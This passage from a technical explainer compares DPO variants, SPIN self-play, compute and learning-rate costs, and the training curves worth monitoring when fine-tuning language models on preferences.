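| DPO-Positive | 1 + λ if the winner is below its reference probability, otherwise 1 | 1 |
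| DPO-Shift | 1 | f, between 0 and 1 |
| Bounded DPO | 1 | λπ/(λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref), for the loser's probabilities |

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed **DPO-Positive** in *Smaug* (2024). It sets a floor on the winner's probability by subtracting a penalty from the margin whenever the winner is less probable than it was under the reference model. Once the winner is back at its reference probability, the loss is ordinary DPO again, which doesn't favour raising the winner's probability over lowering the loser's. In a small simulation by Cho and colleagues, one winner stayed near its starting probability. The floor is also a drawback when the winner is a poor answer whose probability should fall.

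**DPO-Shift** (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead weakens the loser's side by multiplying the loser's implicit reward by a number f below 1. For a small step, the winner then rises if ‖g_w‖² is greater than f × g_w·g_l. In the example with the professor, ‖g_w‖² is 0.65 and g_w·g_l is 0.75, so any f below about 0.87 is enough. With f = 0.75, the winner rises slightly, but the gap between winner and loser grows only 73 per cent as fast as under DPO.

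This trade-off holds whenever the two gradients overlap. Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap on UltraFeedback's test pairs for a Llama 3 8B model after SFT and found it positive for 71.4 per cent of them. For the rest, a smaller f makes the winner's probability rise less. DPO-Shift also no longer follows from the RLHF derivation. The normalising term β log Z(x) cancels only if both rewards have the same coefficient. In DPO-Shift the coefficients differ, which leaves a term (1 − f) β log Z(x) that the loss omits.

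*Rethinking DPO* proposes **Bounded DPO**, which replaces the loser's probability in the margin with a weighted average of its probabilities under the policy (weight λ) and the reference model (weight 1 − λ). This average cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, however improbable the loser becomes under the policy. With λ = 0.5, lowering the loser's probability can therefore add at most 0.693β to the margin, and any further increase has to come from raising the winner's probability. The downward push on the loser starts at half its DPO strength and drops to 9% of it once the loser has a tenth of its original probability.

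Cho and colleagues prove that the winner's probability never falls below (1 − λ) times its reference probability if the loss keeps decreasing. When the loss is below its starting value, the winner's probability divided by the mixture is at least as large as it was at the start, and the mixture can't fall below 1 − λ times its starting value. But the proof covers only a dataset with a single pair, and with many pairs the average loss can fall while one pair gets worse. For that single pair, the best policy also gives the winner a probability of 1, which is the target of SFT. Bounded DPO therefore weakens much of the push away from the loser, which helps most when the winners are no better than the model's own responses.

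**ORPO** drops the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne train a model directly on

L_ORPO = L_SFT(winner) − λ × average of log σ( log( odds(winner) / odds(loser) ) )

where odds(y) = p/(1 − p) and p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If p is 0.5 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the weight on the contrast is 0.40. Unlike in DPO, a pair that starts in the right order begins with a smaller weight. The price is that nothing anchors the policy to its starting point, and the main term is imitation, so the winners have to be worth imitating.

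Cho and colleagues compared most of these losses on Qwen2.5 models, after SFT on the winners. The scores are from IFEval and GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| ORPO | 25.81 | – | – |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

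Bounded DPO scored highest each time, but its inventors ran the comparison. They ran each configuration once, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance alone could move a score there by about two points. The table is therefore weak evidence for any ranking. On GSM8K, DPO with an SFT term scored slightly below plain DPO, whereas adding the term produced a large gain in Pang and colleagues' experiment, where the preferred responses were the model's own correct solutions.

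Another approach is to change the optimiser and keep the loss the same. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) calculate each gradient after shifting the last layer's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time. In a version of the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on training prompts from 80.5 per cent to 77.0, while DPO with the shift raised it to 81.4.

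### Making pairs out of demonstrations

A developer who has demonstrations but no preferences can still use a DPO-style loss by treating the model's own answers as losers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) call this SPIN, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the demonstration data.
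2. Each demonstration becomes a winner, and the model's answer to the same prompt becomes the loser.
3. The model trains on these pairs, with its version from the start of the round as the reference model.

No judge compares the answers. The method assumes that the demonstration is better, which becomes less true as the model improves.

The formula for DPO's target shows where this leads. The losers and the reference model both have the current policy's distribution π_t, so a fully trained round ends at

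π_next(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) × ( π_w(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )^(1/β)

Once the model's distribution π_t equals the demonstrators' distribution π_w, the ratio is 1, the pairs carry no more information, and further training doesn't change the model. SPIN therefore has the same target as SFT.

It may not settle there smoothly. One complete round would reach π_w at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it would overshoot, leaving every log-probability gap on the other side of its target and nine times as far away as it started. Short rounds or a larger β avoid this. Chen, Deng and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for their last round.

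The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT on the same source of demonstrations. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the last added 0.19, which is consistent with a method that has less contrast to learn from as the rounds proceed.

If the model has already memorised the demonstrations during SFT, its outputs can soon become too similar to them to provide contrast for DPO. Feng and Yang built similar pairs for continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, with the real lines as winners and GPT-2's as losers. They removed samples that were nearly identical to the original or too far from it. In two of their three versions, they used half of the sonnets for SFT and the other half for the pairs, so the losers came from prompts the model had not seen.

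### Data, computation and learning rates

For each training example, the two methods need the following:

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | one completion worth imitating | two completions and a judgement between them |
| Forward and backward passes through the policy | one | two |
| Forward passes through the reference model | none | two |
| Usual learning rate for a 7B model | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

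A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. If the completions are equally long, SFT therefore takes as much compute per prompt as about 3 forward passes, and DPO as much as about 8. DPO stages still often take less compute overall because they use less data. For example, Olmo 3 Think trained on 200,000 preference pairs, less than a tenth of the number of its demonstrations.

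The reference model needs memory for its weights, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. The policy needs several times as much, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A developer can avoid keeping the reference model in memory during training by computing its log-probabilities once beforehand, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did in its experiments. This doesn't work for methods that keep sampling new rejected responses, because the pairs must stay fixed.

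The learning rates in the table differ by a factor of 40. Wang and colleagues give 2 × 10⁻⁵ as the usual SFT rate, and Luo and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO on Mistral 7B. The ratio varies. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, *WildTrace* (2026) lists 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for DPO, a factor of 80. Pan and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for further SFT on a model that had already been through SFT, only twice their DPO rate. Much of the usual difference therefore reflects how much the first SFT stage has to change a pretrained model.

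Settings that work for one model also often don't suit another. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates in both stages than the recipe for Llama 3.1 used. Values of β are comparable only when the loss has the same form. The β of 5 listed in *WildTrace* comes from OLMo's recipe, which divides log-probabilities by response length, as the bold-section experiment did.

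### What to watch during training

The main curve in an SFT run is the loss on held-out demonstrations. In DPO, the held-out loss can look good while the model gets worse, because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

The separate log-probabilities of winners and losers show whether the margin grew because the winners' rose or only because the losers' fell further. Common training software records them, along with the implicit rewards, under names such as "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected". These rewards are easy to misread. A Hugging Face forum user asked what it meant that the chosen reward had climbed to 15 and the rejected reward had fallen to −35. With β = 0.1, the winners' log-probability would have risen by 150 and the losers' would have fallen by 350. At a margin of 50, a pair's weight is practically zero, so the run had continued long after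 its pairs stopped having any real effect on the model.

The log-probability of the preferred responses normally falls a little during DPO if the model was first trained on them with SFT. A long, steady fall is a reason to check which other responses are becoming more likely. To do this, Luo and colleagues also plot the log-probability of the model's most confident response. If it rises while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, squeezing is a likely cause.

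These curves don't show whether the answers that gained probability are good. The Olmo 3 developers chose between versions of their models by comparing benchmark scores and reading answers to a fixed set of test questions. For the Instruct models, they also compared scores with answer length, which would show whether a model had merely learned to write longer answers.
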